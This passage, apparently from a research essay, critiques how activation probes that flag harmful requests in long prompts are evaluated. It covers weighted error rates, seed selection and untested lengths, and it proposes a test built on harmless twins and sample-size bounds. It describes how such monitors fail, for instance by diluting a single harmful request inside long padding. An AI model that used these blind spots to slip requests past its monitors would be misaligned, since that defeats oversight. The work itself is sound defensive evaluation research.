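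The overall test errors are a poor basis for comparing designs. The paper reports 3.53% for the attention probe, but applying the stated weights to the probe's nine separate error rates gives about 7.3%. The attention probe is better than the MultiMax-trained probe on the reported errors (3.53% against 5.35%), but slightly worse with the stated weights (7.3% against 7.0%). Neither comparison makes it obvious that the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and the MultiMax-trained probe missed 0.4%.

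A developer can avoid choosing weights by fixing a false-alarm rate and comparing misses at that rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* does this with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% of ordinary chats. Kramár and colleagues also sometimes used hard limits on false alarms, but dropped them because the metric jumped at the limit. Reporting both error rates for each length would avoid the jumps.

### Choosing among random starting points

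Choosing the best of 100 seeds on validation data, as Kramár and colleagues did, lowered the weighted test error by a median of only 0.003 across designs, compared with the median seed. The average gain was 0.008, but most of it came from two designs that use MultiMax pooling. The gap between designs was much larger. Median seeds had an error of about 0.025 for the best design and 0.064 for the linear mean probe, a difference of 0.039. (A table in the appendix gives 0.027 for the best design, which makes the difference 0.037.)

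Always choosing the best seed would have lowered the error by 0.021 on average, so choosing seeds by their performance on short validation prompts achieved only about a third of the possible reduction.

The study gives only the combined error for the full set of seeds. Each seed's miss rate on long attacks would show whether a design handles long prompts reliably or the chosen probe did well by chance.

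### The lengths that studies have tested

Most comparisons of pooling rules provide little evidence about very long prompts. Guan and colleagues capped inputs at 1,536 tokens, and the average was only 442. Even the stored exchanges in *Constitutional Classifiers++* stopped at 20,000 tokens. Many repositories and long documents fall between that length and the near-million-token prompts of the Gemini study, a range these comparisons did not test.

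Testing at only one new length can also be misleading. Stacey and colleagues found this for other kinds of shift between training and test data when they trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. On Llama 3.1 8B, a simple network reading middle-layer activations and a more complex attention-based probe both scored 0.63 on familiar short-answer data, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. When the training data came from other datasets, some of them for the same task, the simple network scored 0.46 and the attention-based probe scored 0.17. When it came from a single dataset for a different task, they scored 0.32 and 0.08. The researchers also surveyed papers on such probes and found that 54% tested only one type of shift.

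### A test that separates the causes

A better test would put the same harmful request into prompts of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million tokens. Including the three shorter prompts would add only 11% to the tokens needed for the longest one alone. At each length, the test should place the request at the start, in the middle and at the end, and report results separately for each position. Some of the padding should be prose instead of code, to distinguish the effect of length from that of content.

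Each attack also needs a harmless twin, which is the same text with a harmless request on a similar subject in the same place. The difference between the probe's scores on the two prompts shows what the request contributes, because the surrounding text affects both scores in much the same way. If the difference shrinks towards zero as the prompt grows, a new threshold will not restore detection. If the difference stays the same while both scores rise or fall, a threshold that varies with length may be enough. The developer still needs ordinary long prompts to measure the false-alarm rate, since the twins are harder to distinguish from attacks than typical traffic is.

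Another version of the test keeps the harmful share of the text constant as the prompt grows, as in the *LongGuard* experiments on guard models. If a mean probe works in this version but fails with a single harmful request, the cause is dilution. If it fails in both, the activations have probably changed too. The developer can check this by recording the token scores within the request at each length. If those scores stay the same while the pooled score falls, the pooling rule is causing the failure. If the token scores also fall, a different pooling rule may not help.

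### How many prompts the test needs

A probe that makes no errors in a test may still have a substantial error rate. If it makes none on n independent inputs, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Three of the Gemini designs missed none of the 231 long attacks, but their true miss rates could be as high as about 1.3%. The attention probe raised no false alarms on 812 long harmless prompts, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.4%, or 4,000 flags per million harmless prompts. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a test needs about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

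Dividing the results by position requires more attacks. If the 231 were spread evenly over three positions, each position would have 77, and no misses among 77 would still allow a miss rate of up to 3.8%. Comparing two good probes requires even more, about 1,500 attacks per probe for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 3% miss rate from a 5% one at the usual significance level. Testing both probes on the same attacks usually reduces this number, because attacks that both catch or both miss don't affect the comparison.

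These calculations count independent requests. Placing one request at three positions in prompts of four lengths makes twelve prompts, but they are not independent, because a request whose wording is unusually easy to detect will be easy to detect in most of them. Repeating a request this way helps measure how length affects its detection, but estimating how often the probe misses new attacks requires more distinct requests.
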